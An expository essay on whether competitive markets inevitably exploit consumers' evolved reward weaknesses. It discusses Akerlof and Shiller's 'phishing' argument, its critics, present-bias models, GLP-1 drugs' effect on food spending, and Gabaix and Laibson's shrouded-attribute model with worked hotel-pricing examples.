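# Whether Competitive Markets Inevitably Exploit Consumers' Evolved Reward Weaknesses

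## What it means for a market to exploit a weakness

Economists have usually defended competitive markets on the ground that sellers must offer something customers want. In *Phishing for Phools* (2015), George Akerlof and Robert Shiller argued that the same pressure also harms customers. Customers sometimes want the wrong thing or misjudge what they are getting, and a seller who declines to profit from that leaves the profit for a rival. In a passage of their preface quoted in the economist Robert Sugden's *Disengaging liberalism from rationality*, they write that competitive pressure to deceive and manipulate "inevitably" leads people to overpay for products they do not need.

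A seller exploits a buyer when the seller earns more because the buyer makes a mistake or gives in to an urge, and the buyer ends up worse off by a stated standard. A baker who sells bread to hungry people earns money from their appetite but does not exploit them. Regret alone is weak evidence of exploitation, since people also regret ordinary purchases such as haircuts. Without a stated standard, critics could call any product they dislike exploitative, and much of the dispute over Akerlof and Shiller's work is about which standard they were using.

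### Why economists expect competition to serve buyers

The expectation that self-interest in a market serves the public goes back to Adam Smith, who described a merchant pursuing his own gain and benefiting the public as if "led by an invisible hand". Its modern form is the first fundamental theorem of welfare economics, which states that every competitive equilibrium of an idealised market economy is Pareto efficient. A competitive equilibrium is, roughly, a state in which every good trades at a single price that balances purchases and sales. An outcome is Pareto efficient when no one can become better off, by their own preferences, without someone else becoming worse off.

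At the going prices, each shopper picks the bundle they like best among those they can afford, so any bundle they would prefer must cost more than they have. A rearrangement that made one shopper better off and none worse off would therefore cost more than all the goods in the economy are worth, which is impossible. The argument assumes, among other things, that there is no monopoly power, no costs that fall on third parties and no gaps in information between buyer and seller. Efficiency does not require fairness, so an efficient outcome can leave some people with almost nothing.

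That argument depends mainly on "what the shopper likes best" meaning both what the shopper picks and what is good for the shopper. Sugden points out that preferences in these models both guide people's choices and measure how well they are doing. Bernheim and Taubinsky describe the standard assumption as the view that people "always choose what is best for them". The assumption is convenient because it lets economists judge welfare from choices alone. If someone would choose the salad over the sandwich, the economist concludes that the salad leaves them better off.

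Akerlof and Shiller accept the theorem but reject the assumption. They borrow an image from capuchin monkeys, which experimenters had taught to trade and which showed a taste for sweet fruit snacks. On their account, people also have two sets of tastes, one for what is good for them and another, like a monkey on the shoulder, that determines what they choose. In the slides for a talk, *Phishing for phools*, Akerlof (2016) concluded that market equilibrium is still optimal, but only for the monkey's tastes.

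The theorem is often paired with consumer sovereignty, the principle that buyers' own choices are the standard by which to judge production. The economist William Harold Hutt coined the phrase in a 1936 book, drawing an analogy between buying goods and voting (Desmarais-Tremblay, *W. H. Hutt and the Conceptualization of Consumers' Sovereignty*). The idea puzzled readers at first but later became a widespread assumption of economic theory. Hutt had little interest in showing that consumers choose well. He was concerned with who should hold power in a free society (Persky 1993, *Retrospectives*). A defender of consumer sovereignty can therefore accept that shoppers make mistakes and still want them in charge, much as a supporter of democracy can with voters. Evidence of bad choices damages the welfare argument for markets far more than it damages Hutt's argument.

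### Appetites that misfire

A reward weakness is an attraction to something that once signaled a benefit but that a product can now provide without the benefit. Sweetness is the standard example, and novelty and other people's approval are plausible others.

The idea has roots in the study of animal behaviour. Herring gull chicks peck at the red patch on a parent's yellow beak. Niko Tinbergen tested which features of the beak trigger the pecking, and *Tinbergen revisited* (ten Cate, Bruins and colleagues, 2009) repeated and extended those experiments. Tinbergen and a colleague also found that chicks peck faster at a thin red rod with three white stripes than at a real bill. Biologists call such an object a supernormal stimulus because it produces a stronger response than the natural object the response evolved for. However, chicks quickly adjust their pecking with experience.

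A cuckoo chick is a closer parallel to a market than a striped rod is, because nobody benefits from the rod. The chick's exaggerated begging call induces other birds to feed it at the expense of their own young. The rat study *Intense Sweetness Surpasses Cocaine Reward* (2007) gives the same example and suggests that heavily sweetened drinks may work on people in a similar way, because mammals' sweet receptors mostly evolved where sugar was scarce. The suggestion about people is speculation, since the study tested rats choosing between sweetness and cocaine.

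The speculation rests on a more general account, evolutionary mismatch. *Evolutionary Mismatch, Stress, and Competition* (2026) describes the taste for sweetness as a rule, "if food tastes sweet, eat it now." The rule served people well when sweetness meant ripe fruit that would soon be gone. But surroundings can change much faster than inherited rules, and the same rule now operates in a supermarket. Steven Pinker's example is strawberry cheesecake, which combines the sweetness of fruit, the creaminess of fat and the coolness of fresh water. The account is easy to overextend. *Is eating behavior manipulated by the gastrointestinal microbiota?* argues that past scarcity is not enough to explain unhealthy eating. *Hunger and Satiety Gauge Reward Sensitivity*, which relays the cheesecake example, notes a continuing dispute over what separates a supernormal stimulus from an ordinary one and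 whether seeking one out does any harm.

Wanting something and liking it are separate processes in the brain, and one can change without the other. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) reviews the evidence. Rats that had lost almost all the dopamine in the relevant brain regions stopped pursuing food, yet they still made the usual facial expressions of pleasure when researchers put a sweet solution in their mouths. When researchers stimulated the dopamine system instead, rats worked harder for food but liked it no better. In people, a ten-year study of drinkers found that those who developed an alcohol disorder came to want alcohol more, while their liking for it stayed high and steady. Some Parkinson's patients on drugs that stimulate dopamine receptors develop strong new urges to gamble, shop or binge.

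If people can come to want something more without enjoying it more, a sale is weaker evidence of benefit than the revealed-preference assumption implies. But Robinson and Berridge developed their theory to explain addiction in vulnerable people, and they stress that many people who use drugs never become addicted. Evidence of a similar pattern in compulsive gamblers and binge eaters is more recent. These findings are weak grounds for conclusions about an ordinary shopper buying a chocolate bar, who may like it as much as they want it.

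### Mistakes and urges

Akerlof and Shiller count two things as psychological weakness: biases that lead buyers to misread the situation, and emotions that override their common sense. The literature often doesn't distinguish between them, but they require different evidence.

A bank customer who picks an account without noticing the overdraft charge has made a mistake about a price, and a clear warning might have changed the decision. Someone who buys a doughnut knowing the price and the calories, then regrets it an hour later, has given in to an urge. It is much less obvious what information would have changed the doughnut buyer's decision.

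Douglas Bernheim (2016) gives the distinction a firmer basis. He imagines a woman, Norma, choosing between a red box of apples and a yellow box of pears. She takes the yellow box because she misremembers it as holding bananas, which she prefers to apples. If she had looked inside, she would have taken the red one. She misjudged the boxes, and her choice was a mistake by the standard of her own taste in fruit. Bernheim claims that behavioural economists have shown many such errors about means, but none about ends. When an analyst objects that people like some experience "too much", Bernheim sees only a difference of opinion about the good life.

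If he is right, we can judge the harm of a mistake against what the buyer would have chosen with a correct understanding. Urges provide no such standard, as Sugden argues against Akerlof and Shiller. They write that people make decisions that "NO ONE COULD POSSIBLY WANT", and give alcoholism as an example. Sugden replies that no one decides to become an alcoholic, but people do decide to have another drink, and they can want that drink. In his view, a market that supplies it gives people opportunities they have reason to value, whether or not their preferences are consistent over time.

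This reply works well for doughnuts but poorly for overdraft charges. Sugden limits his defence to practices that do not deceive, and his formal argument assumes that people never want a transaction that plainly costs them more money than another one on offer. A customer who pays more for the same account because they didn't notice a charge has made such a transaction. Even the urge to drink can also involve a mistake. Sugden concedes that if most drinkers think "it won't happen to me", and it happens to many of them, then the population as a whole is objectively biased.

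Present bias shows how. The term describes a tendency to give extra weight to whatever is happening now. O'Donoghue and Rabin (1999), in *Doing It Now or Later*, illustrate it with an unpleasant task that takes seven hours on 1 April or eight hours on 15 April. Asked in February, almost everyone would pick the seven hours. When 1 April comes, most people are apt to put it off. In the simplest version of their model, a person at date t values the future as

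u(t) + β × [u(t+1) + u(t+2) + … + u(T)]

where u is how good or bad each date feels and β, for a present-biased person, is below one. Count each hour of work as a cost of one. In February both dates lie ahead, so the comparison is 7β against 8β and the shorter task wins. On 1 April it is 7 against 8β, and the person postpones whenever β is below seven eighths. Nothing about the task has changed in between.

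Much then depends on whether consumers foresee a hidden charge or their own later behaviour. A naive consumer does not. In February, for example, the naive worker sincerely expects to start on 1 April. A sophisticated consumer foresees the problem and acts on it, perhaps by arranging a penalty for delay. Similarly, a naive bank customer ignores the overdraft fee when choosing an account, while a sophisticated one keeps the balance above zero.

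O'Donoghue and Rabin show that foresight about one's own present bias helps with tasks that are unpleasant now and rewarding later, but can backfire with pleasures that come before their drawbacks. Suppose a bottle of wine is worth 3 if opened this year, 5 next year and 8 the year after, and its owner has a β of one half, so future value counts half as much as present value. The naive owner compares 3 now with half of 8, waits, and then opens the bottle next year for 5. The sophisticated owner knows that next year's self will give in, compares 3 now with half of 5, and opens the bottle at once. An owner without present bias would wait for the 8. Learning about one's own weakness is therefore a less dependable defence against an urge than against a hidden fee, although people who know their weakness also buy protection from it, which firms have a reason to sell too.

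One possible standard for urges is the long-run view, which is how a fully informed person would wish in advance to behave later. O'Donoghue and Rabin call it the natural view in most situations, though few of their own comparisons depend on it, because in most of them one outcome is, roughly speaking, better from every point in time at which the person might judge. Another standard is whether the buyer liked the thing as much as they wanted it. Neither is as widely accepted as the standard for a plain mistake about price, and the verdict on a seller of crisps might depend on whether we use the buyer's wishes in advance or at the time of purchase.

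Most of the economic evidence is about consumers' mistakes. Heidhues and Kőszegi's survey *Behavioral Industrial Organization* (2018) calls dealings between well-informed firms and consumers who make systematic mistakes "by far the largest topic" in the field. It sorts the mistakes that lead to unexpected charges into misreading the contract, misjudging one's own future use, and misunderstanding a statistical fact, as when a patient trusts a quack because of one recovery. It adds that theory was well ahead of empirical work. But evolved reward weaknesses mainly involve urges, so a finding about bank fees applies to them only by analogy, and the analogy is weakest when buyers know exactly what they are buying.

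### How strong a claim "inevitably" makes

Markets exploit weaknesses through free entry, which means that any firm may enter a market, so unusual profits attract rivals. If a stall selling sticky buns by an airport gate earns more than the same investment would earn elsewhere, someone will open a second. According to Commonweal's review of their book, Akerlof and Shiller compare the process to supermarket checkouts, where shoppers keep moving to the shortest queue until the queues even out.

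In an interview with Hui Tong of the International Monetary Fund, Akerlof applied this to weaknesses without qualification. He said some investors will look for unusual profits in other people's failings, leading to a "phishing equilibrium" in which businesses have taken every opportunity for above-normal profit. On this strong reading, firms exploit every profitable weakness in every competitive market. The claim is easy to test, because it would fail as a universal law if firms in even one competitive market left a profitable trick unused, or if rivals won customers by dropping it.

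The claim can also be read weakly, to mean that some exploitation exists in any market economy, which hardly anyone would dispute. A single case in an economy is enough to prove this for that economy, and a collection of cases, however long, cannot by itself prove anything stronger. Nothing in this reading is specific to competition, since monopolists and state shops can cheat people too.

The claim is more useful when read conditionally, as meaning that under specifiable conditions competition alone does not remove exploitation. Heidhues and Kőszegi reach a similar conclusion about consumers' mistakes. They find that market forces generally do not eliminate the effects of these mistakes, although in their simplest model competition returns the whole gain to buyers through a lower advertised price. Testing the conditional claim in a real market requires finding out what the firm gained from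 the weakness, whether buyers learned or left, and whether rivals undercut the practice or copied it.

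## The argument that competition forces firms to exploit weaknesses

Akerlof dates the idea to conversations with the psychologist Daniel Kahneman about 25 years before the book. Akerlof told Tong that Kahneman had described people as machines prone to error, and had said that economics rests on equilibrium, a state in which nobody passes up an opportunity to profit. Akerlof combined these ideas and treated people's errors as another opportunity for someone to profit.

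The argument has four steps: buyers have weaknesses; exploiting some of them is profitable; with free entry, some seller will exploit them; and firms that refuse lose out to firms that do, until they give in or close. Akerlof and Shiller call this practice "phishing", meaning getting people to do things that serve the "phisherman" but not the target. They call anyone who falls for it a "phool".

### Slot machines and cinnamon rolls

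Akerlof and Shiller trace the history of the slot machine in *Nobel Laureate Economists Say Free Market Competition Rewards Deception and Manipulation*, an excerpt from their book. The term once covered any vending machine, and in the 1890s these machines sold chewing gum, cigars and a quick look at the city directory. They used a lock that a coin would open, and someone soon attached it to a game of chance. A newspaper of the time dated the first gambling versions to 1893. By 1899 the Los Angeles Times reported that almost every saloon had one to six of them, crowded with players from morning to night. Akerlof and Shiller credit regulators, not rival sellers, with driving the machines out of ordinary public life.

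Modern slot machines keep people playing even when they understand what they are doing. Mollie, a hotel reservationist in Las Vegas whom the researcher Natasha Schüll met at Gamblers Anonymous, expects to lose and keeps pressing the button until her money is gone. A warning label would not help her, because she is acting on an urge, not a false belief. Akerlof and Shiller also point to Nevada, where supermarkets and petrol stations have slot machines and the average adult spends 4 percent of income on gambling, nine times the national average. Some of that gap may reflect who chooses to live in Nevada.

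Akerlof and Shiller's everyday example is Cinnabon, a chain that sells iced cinnamon rolls. Kiladze (2015), in *Nobel laureate is attacking age-old economic rules (he’s also Mr. Janet Yellen)*, puts the roll at 880 calories and relays their explanation that the chain picks airports and train stations because customers in a rush are less discerning. The smell draws people in, and the calorie count is there but hard to find. Their argument is about markets rather than one company, because they think someone else would sooner or later have had a similar idea. They write that "The free-market system exploits our weaknesses automatically," a line the economist Arnold Kling quotes in his review for Econlib.

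The last step in Akerlof and Shiller's argument relies on selection. Managers with fewer qualms tend to replace those who hold back, so even firms run by people of real integrity "will usually have to" phish to survive. Akerlof and Shiller allow that social norms slow this down, and their "usually" is much weaker than the "inevitably" earlier in the same preface.

### What the monkey wants

Akerlof and Shiller object to this because they think buyers don't end up better off. They use the monkey on the shoulder to argue the point, and Residua's *On Monkey-on-the-Shoulder Tastes* (2015) summarises the thought experiment behind it. Suppose that the capuchins who had learned to trade had large incomes and could buy from human sellers. The market would reach an equilibrium in which every monkey got what it chose. But judging by their love of fruit roll-ups filled with marshmallow fluff, the monkeys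 would become anxious, malnourished, addicted and sick. Akerlof and Shiller think that human shoppers are in a similar position.

It is easier to see that a malnourished monkey chose badly than that a person eating a cinnamon roll did, and the critical reviews emphasise this difference. Mises Wire's *Is Eating a Cinnamon Roll Irrational?* accuses Akerlof and Shiller of equating what people really want with what is objectively good for them, as if nobody could knowingly accept the calories for the pleasure. The economist Alex Tabarrok goes to his favourite supermarket hoping to buy something he hadn't planned to, and is disappointed if he doesn't. He also cites a story in which Shiller tried gourmet cat food to find out whether it really tasted good, and suggests that Shiller could have watched the cat instead.

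Akerlof and Shiller anticipate readers asking who they are to judge other people's choices. They answer that people make decisions which a bit of their own common sense would tell them are not to their benefit. But their evidence is mostly about outcomes no one wants, such as being obese or lying awake over bills. They cite a study of more than 120,000 people, mainly nurses, who gained an average of 3.35 pounds every four years, and whose weight gain the researchers linked most strongly to crisps. The study is decent evidence that crisps make people gain weight, but it doesn't show whether the participants would have given up crisps to avoid the weight.

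Kling asks for an objective way to tell satisfying a want from manipulating one, and the book doesn't provide it. His objection is weaker against Mollie's case than against Cinnabon's, because Mollie goes to Gamblers Anonymous to stop gambling, and her own wish to stop provides a standard. Akerlof and Shiller offer no comparable evidence about people who buy cinnamon rolls.

### What free entry shows

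If some buyers do have a weakness by their own standard, the profit in exploiting it depends on how many have it. A trick that catches one customer in fifty may not cover its costs, especially if it puts off some of the others. Kling complains that the book gives no such figures for Cinnabon, and his impression is that the vast majority of people walk straight past the shop. Tabarrok makes a similar point about credit cards, since Akerlof and Shiller themselves report that about half of Americans say they always pay the bill in full. Cass Sunstein, in a largely sympathetic review for The New York Review of Books, suggests that markets may split into sophisticates who avoid the trap and phools who flock to it, or more accurately that buyers lie along a continuum.

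When a trick is profitable, free entry makes it very likely that someone will use it. Gary Galles, reviewing the book for the Independent Institute, objects that many people would accept a lower return to make their money decently, so profitable tricks may go unused. But Akerlof and Shiller's argument requires only a few unscrupulous entrepreneurs who can raise the money to expand. Galles's objection is stronger against the last step of the argument, because sellers content with a lower return can stay in business alongside the unscrupulous ones.

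If firms can enter a market freely, exploitative products will be on sale, but they won't necessarily drive out decent ones. For example, an airport fruit stall might need 60 customers a day to survive and have 100. If a cinnamon-roll shop opens next door and draws away 30, the stall earns less but stays open. If the shop draws away 50, the fruit seller has to close or start baking. The outcome also depends on what the sellers compete for. If the airport rents its only site to the highest bidder, and rolls earn more than fruit, the fruit seller loses the site no matter how many customers would still have come. A hidden charge can have a similar effect when it pays for a lower advertised price, because the honest seller then looks expensive.

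The book's best case for the last step is credit-rating agencies, which grade how likely a bond is to default and had built up their reputations over almost a century. Akerlof told Tong that the firms seeking ratings once wanted accurate ones and would not leave over a low grade. As finance became more competitive, an agency that gave low grades lost business, because the firms that chose the agency gained from inflated grades while investors bore the losses. The agencies ended up systematically overrating mortgage-backed securities. By contrast, a person who regrets buying a cinnamon roll is harmed by their own choice and can stop going to the shop.

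Critics dispute even this case. Kling notes that many banks kept the securities they had created, which looks more like self-deception than a swindle, and that regulators had given the rating agencies their central role. Galles adds that official barriers shielded the agencies from new competitors. If he is right, the market lacked free entry, and competition for clients among a few protected firms corrupted the ratings.

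*Phorced to phish* (D’Qrill and Hendricks, 2018) offers a formal argument against the idea that firms must phish. It starts from a salesman who talks a customer into a bigger phone plan than she needs, in a market where each company phishes because it expects the others to. It analyses such markets with evolutionary game theory, which studies how strategies spread or die out depending on how well they perform. It finds that honest trading can be an advantage under certain circumstances, and that a phishing equilibrium can benefit consumers instead of the people trying to trick them. A model like this cannot show how often real markets meet the conditions.

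Kling's broader complaint is that the argument proves too much. On his reading, phools will buy at any price and phishermen will supply without limit. Everyone should then have an empty bank account by now, and the sensible response would be to avoid trade altogether. Yet in many markets decent firms predominate and most transactions benefit both sides, which he attributes to competition, cultural norms and regulation working together. Akerlof and Shiller, who call themselves admirers of the free market, could accept most of this, but Kling is right that they give no criteria for predicting where phishing will be worst.

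Sunstein has the same worry but is more sympathetic. He agrees that the invisible hand itself causes phishing, but he doubts that Akerlof and Shiller's explanation, which relies on the stories people tell themselves, leads to testable predictions. He would rather examine each kind of failure separately, distinguishing between confusing closing costs on a house, tobacco addiction, and present bias in credit card use.

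Other reviewers say the blame is misplaced. Galles blames self-interest and people's willingness to take advantage of others, and the Cato Institute's reviewer points out that scams are older than markets, since the book itself treats the Garden of Eden as one. I don't think anyone disputes the history, but it doesn't answer the book's claim. Akerlof and Shiller say outright that the problem is not that there are a lot of evil people. Greed exists with or without competition, but competition matters in their account because it affects which sellers prosper.

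Akerlof replied that the critics had underrated how radical the idea is within economics. He told Kiladze that it challenges "the whole notion that whatever markets do is going to be right". This is a much weaker claim than that exploitation is inevitable. In a late chapter of the book, about people who resist phishing, Akerlof and Shiller also make a concession that Galles seizes on. They write that honest businesspeople have "both moral and economic reasons to out the phishermen". If exposing a rival's trick wins customers, a firm can profit without using the trick itself.

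### Selling the cure

Free entry also lets in sellers who help consumers resist their own weaknesses. In FEE's *Does Cinnabon Prove We’re Phools?* (2015), the economist Donald Boudreaux says that Akerlof and Shiller apply the logic of entrepreneurship only halfway. He argues that if customers truly wish they didn't buy cinnamon rolls, someone can profit by helping them stop, so a market full of unhappy phools is not in equilibrium. His examples, which he admits are not very good, are a device that blocks the smell and an "Odysseus Plan" whose members owe $50 for every $5 they spend at Cinnabon by card. Diet products and app blockers are real attempts to sell this kind of help.

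Boudreaux anticipates the objection that nobody sells an Odysseus Plan. He replies that customers may be happy with their rolls, or that the harm may be too small to be worth preventing. Both are possible, but this makes his position very hard to refute, because he can take a cure as evidence that the market worked and the lack of one as evidence that nothing much was wrong. He leaves out a third explanation, that the people who most need protection may not know it. A naive customer who expects to walk past the counter tomorrow without buying won't pay for the plan today. A sophisticated customer might sign up and then get around the plan by paying cash for the roll.

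Weight-loss drugs now provide a much better test than nose plugs. Ozempic, Wegovy and similar medicines mimic GLP-1, a hormone that signals fullness to the brain (Ceurstemont, 2026, *How weight-loss drugs could make junk foods healthier for everyone*). In a survey by the consultancy PwC, 21 percent of US households included a current user, up from 9 percent in January 2025 (*GLP-1 consumer trends 2026*, 2026).

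Cornell researchers found that households with at least one user of GLP-1 drugs cut their grocery spending by 5.3 percent within six months, according to the abstract quoted by Human Progress. Spending on savoury snacks fell by 10.1 percent, and spending at fast-food chains, coffee shops and limited-service restaurants fell by 8.0 percent. Only yogurt spending rose by a statistically significant amount. The changes lasted through the first year but weakened somewhat after six months. Gizmodo reports that about a third of the households stopped using the drugs during the study, and their grocery spending returned to its original level. Candy and other unhealthy food made up a larger share of some former users' purchases than before.

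Entrepreneurs did find a way to help people resist food, as Boudreaux said they would. But by his own reasoning, the drugs' success suggests that the problem was real, at least for the people who pay for them. This evidence is limited, since many users take the drugs for diabetes, and buying fewer crisps when less hungry doesn't show that the earlier purchases were mistakes. The drugs also came late. The nurses in Akerlof and Shiller's example had been gaining weight since the late 1970s. And free entry explains only part of the success, because drug companies developed these medicines under patents, which keep rivals out.

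Food sellers have begun to adapt to GLP-1 drugs. Ceurstemont describes smaller portions with more nutrients, and Oklahoma State University reports a "meal in one" bar for GLP-1 users and a "GLP-1 Support" section on Smoothie King's menu. The pressure to adapt may grow, since CBS News' *Here's how GLP-1 drugs are changing people's shopping habits* cites a forecast of more than 60 million American users by 2030, over twice the current number. For now, the direct loss to snack makers looks modest. If a fifth of households cut their snack spending by a tenth, total sales fall by roughly 2 percent, and snack makers still have plenty of reason to keep selling crisps to everyone else.

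Sellers of cures face the same temptations as sellers of rolls. Akerlof and Shiller describe how Daniel Pinkham noticed in the 1880s that women in New York worried about kidney problems, and wrote home suggesting that the family firm add these to the list of ailments its pills would remedy. Buyers need someone to check such claims, and a modern drug company can't do what Pinkham suggested because the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires randomised trials. Even so, Akerlof and Shiller cite estimates that Vioxx, an anti-inflammatory on sale from 1999 to 2004, caused 26,000 to 56,000 cardiovascular deaths in the United States.

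### Officials and voters make mistakes too

Government officials are prone to error, just as shoppers are. Nearly a decade before Akerlof and Shiller's *Phishing for Phools* (2015), Glaeser (2006) argued in *Paternalism and Psychology* that evidence of human error should make people more wary of government decisions, not less. He starts from a premise close to theirs, expecting more errors when a seller profits from them and fewer when the person deciding has a strong reason to get things right.

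His first model concerns an activity such as smoking, with a benefit B. Its true cost is C + ε, which is more than B, but a person who hasn't learned the truth may believe that the cost is only C, which is less. Before investigating, people think a high or a low cost equally likely. They keep paying for information until

K′(P) = ½ × (C + ε − B)

where P is the probability of learning the truth and K′(P) is the cost of raising it a little further. An official deciding for them faces the same equation, except that the right-hand side shrinks to reflect how much less the official cares about a citizen's welfare than the citizen does. Say that a wrong decision costs the smoker 100. The smoker investigates until the marginal cost reaches 50, while an official who cares a tenth as much stops at 5.

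Voters do little better, because a voter's effort to learn the truth matters only if that one vote decides the election. Even a voter who puts the chance at 5 percent, which is far too high, has a twentieth of the shopper's incentive. In another of Glaeser's models, a firm pays to spread the error. If one bureaucrat decides for everyone, the firm needs to persuade only the bureaucrat, which should be cheaper than persuading millions of consumers. As support, he notes that ten companies each spent more on advertising in 2004 than all the candidates for Congress and the presidency raised that year. He concedes that such totals don't measure what it costs to change a mind.

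Glaeser calls his examples "far from definitive", and they leave room for a good deal of regulation. They compare a shopper's decision with an official's decision to allow or forbid an activity for everyone, which is a much stronger intervention than making a bank print its overdraft fee in large type. He grants that a government can spread the cost of learning something over many people, as when one agency tests a drug for a whole country. He assumes mistaken beliefs throughout, so his models don't cover Mollie. For problems of self-control, he thinks the best response is always to offer more tools and contracts that help people restrain themselves, a view close to Boudreaux's.

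Akerlof and Shiller accept much of the premise. They list bad government among the four main harms of phishing, and say that voters tend to choose whoever makes them most comfortable. According to the Cato review, they also admit that drug companies can phish the FDA by using their freedom in how they design and report trials. They answer with "weak capture", the idea that industries influence regulators but regulation still constrains those industries and on balance serves the public. One decision they mention fits this idea. In 2010 the gaming board of Nevada, a state friendly to gambling, rejected a proposal to let convenience-store customers take their change as credit on a slot machine. But the Cato reviewer is right that they don't explain how to stop companies from phishing regulators.

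Tabarrok also points to a bias in the opposite direction. People notice the patients a bad drug kills and overlook those who die waiting for a good one, so if attention is as limited as Akerlof and Shiller believe, we should expect the FDA to be too cautious. In lectures at Yale in 2012, Sunstein called objections of this general kind plausible but "unhelpfully abstract", because they depend on facts that may not hold in a given case. He later made much the same criticism of Akerlof and Shiller.

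Even the decline in smoking, an apparent success, can divide the two sides. Akerlof describes walking past smokers outside his office building, who avoid his gaze because they know what he is thinking. He and Shiller credit such disapproval with cutting the share of Americans who smoke by more than half. Glaeser worries that official campaigns to stigmatise a habit act like a tax on people's peace of mind but raise no revenue, and that they can lead to hatred of those who continue.

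## Hotel extras and printer ink

Akerlof and Shiller concede that honest firms can gain by exposing dishonest ones, but this is true only if exposure wins customers. Gabaix and Laibson's *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets* (2006) shows when it doesn't. Their model also gives a condition for predicting where a trick will survive, which Kling found missing from *Phishing for Phools*.

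The model covers markets in which sellers advertise the price of a main product and earn money on an extra. The price of the extra is a shrouded attribute if the seller could easily reveal it but chooses to hide it. In the early 2000s, for example, inkjet manufacturers advertised cheap printers, but the patented cartridges cost about ten times as much as the printer over its life. Someone with a $50 printer who printed ten pages a day at 10 cents a page would spend $1,460 on printing over four years. Hewlett-Packard's website put the cost of printing more clicks from a printer's home page than any other information about the printer. Moving it closer would have cost almost nothing, so Gabaix and Laibson conclude that the company was hiding it deliberately.

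### Why silence should backfire

An older line of theory predicts that hiding a price won't work. Six hotels might charge 0, 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 for parking, and guests might know these prices but not which hotel charges which. If all six hotels stay silent, guests expect to pay the average, 25, so the hotel with free parking has a good reason to announce its price. The average among the silent hotels then rises to 30, so the hotel that charges 10 announces its price too. This continues until only the most expensive hotel is silent, and guests correctly infer that it charges 50. Economists call this process unravelling.

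Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved a version for a salesman who can conceal facts about a product but can't lie about them. If communication costs nothing and the buyer can tell when something is missing, the buyer responds with "extreme skepticism" and assumes the worst. The salesman then does best by disclosing everything.

Real people are more trusting. *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2015) tested this in a laboratory game with 324 participants. One player saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and chose whether to show it to another player, who had to guess it. The first player earned more when the guess was high, and the second earned more when it was accurate. About 95 percent of players with a 4 or a 5 showed it. Most players with a 2 hid it, which earned them more because the guessers overestimated hidden numbers.

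Without feedback, the guessers didn't become suspicious enough even after 45 rounds. General statistics on how often players disclosed each number, which one group received late in the session, weren't enough to change this. The guessers did become suspicious enough when the experimenters revealed the true number after every round and had players switch roles at random. Hotel guests rarely get feedback that clear. The guessers also had the advantage of knowing that a number was missing, whereas someone booking a room may not think about parking at all.

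### The condition for hiding

Gabaix and Laibson's naive guests are people of this kind. They choose a hotel by its room price alone and buy the extras once they arrive. Sophisticated guests can't see the hidden prices either, but they correctly expect them to be high and arrange in advance to avoid buying the extras. For example, they take a taxi instead of renting a car and paying to park it at the hotel.

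Let α be the share of guests who are naive, and e the money and trouble it takes to avoid the extras. Let p̄, which is greater than e, be the most the hotel can charge for the extras before guests complain, leave or find a last-minute way around the charge. For simplicity, assume that the extras cost the hotel nothing to provide and that advertising their price is free.

The hotel has two sensible options. It can hide the price, charge p̄ and sell only to naive guests, which brings in α × p̄ per guest on average. Or it can advertise a price of e, which is just low enough for sophisticated guests to buy as well, and earn e from everyone. Hiding pays better when α × p̄ is greater than e, or

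α > e / p̄

This is the condition in the paper's first proposition. Competition then pushes the room price down until the hotel breaks even. If a room costs the hotel c, the room price is

p = c − α × p̄ when hotels hide the price of extras

p = c − e when they advertise it

In the published paper, these formulas also include a term for profit per customer, which is zero under perfect competition. Sarver's lecture slides, *Shrouded Attributes* (2024), extend the condition to extras that cost the hotel ĉ to provide. This lowers the threshold to (e − ĉ) / (p̄ − ĉ), so hotels will hide the price of a costly extra even when fewer guests are naive.

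### Who pays for the cheap room

Suppose a room costs the hotel 100, and the hotel can charge up to 50 for extras that cost it nothing. Avoiding the extras takes a guest effort worth 10, and 60 percent of guests are naive. That share is above the threshold of 10/50, or 20 percent, so hotels hide the price of the extras. Extras bring in an average of 30 per guest, and competition lowers the room price to 70. A naive guest pays 70 for the room and 50 for the extras, or 120 in total. A sophisticated guest pays 70 and spends effort worth 10 to avoid the extras, for a total of 80.

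Out of 100 guests, the 60 naive ones together pay 1,200 more than their rooms cost. The 40 sophisticated ones together pay 1,200 less than theirs cost, but 400 of that saving is wasted on the trouble of avoiding extras that the hotel could have provided for free. This leaves them 800 better off than if everyone had paid 100.

The hotels make no profit from this pricing because competition passes the money from extras on to guests through lower room prices, unless something stops those prices from falling far enough. But if only one hotel gave up the extra revenue, it would have to charge 100 for a room, and naive guests would see a rival offering one for 70. This supports Akerlof and Shiller's claim that a firm may have to use a trick to survive, even though the trick brings it no extra profit.

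Whether the cross-subsidy is unfair depends on who the naive customers are. Heidhues and Kőszegi describe British bank accounts, where overdraft charges help to pay for free banking and the people who incur them repeatedly have much lower incomes than other customers. They cite a judge who called this a "reverse Robin Hood exercise." By contrast, hotel guests who overlook parking charges may be no poorer than those who take taxis.

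### The curse of debiasing

A hotel without hidden charges could try to end the practice by telling customers about its rivals' charges. The economist Carl Shapiro argued in 1995 that competition would work this way. If hidden prices cause waste, a firm can offer a lower total price, explain it to buyers and keep part of the saving as profit.

Gabaix and Laibson's reply features a chain called Transparent, which warns guests about the extras at Hilton and offers its own for free. In the example above, Transparent would charge 100 for a room. After seeing its advertisement, naive guests understand that Hilton will charge them 50 for extras, but also that they can book Hilton's room for 70, spend 10 on avoiding the extras and pay 20 less than at Transparent. So they stay with Hilton. To win them over, Transparent would have to charge less than 80, which is below its cost of 100.

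Gabaix and Laibson call this the "curse of debiasing", where debiasing means correcting people's mistakes. Each guest who is debiased saves 40, because their total cost falls from 120 to 80. But Hilton loses revenue and Transparent gains no customers, so neither has a reason to correct the mistake. Hilton also loses 30 on each sophisticated guest, but it can't drive them away by raising its room price because the naive guests would leave too.

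Shapiro was right that hiding prices is wasteful, but the waste is too small for his remedy to work. A rival that eliminated it could save each informed guest 10, but the hotel that hides its prices already gives them a discount of 30 on the room. Gabaix and Laibson suggest calculating this ratio of subsidy to waste, here 3, for different markets and checking whether sellers hide more where it is higher. The ratio can also differ between extras at the same hotel. If a hotel could charge at most 12 for breakfast, and going without it cost guests 10, the threshold share of naive guests would be 83 percent. A hotel with 60 percent naive guests would then advertise its breakfast price and hide its parking charge.

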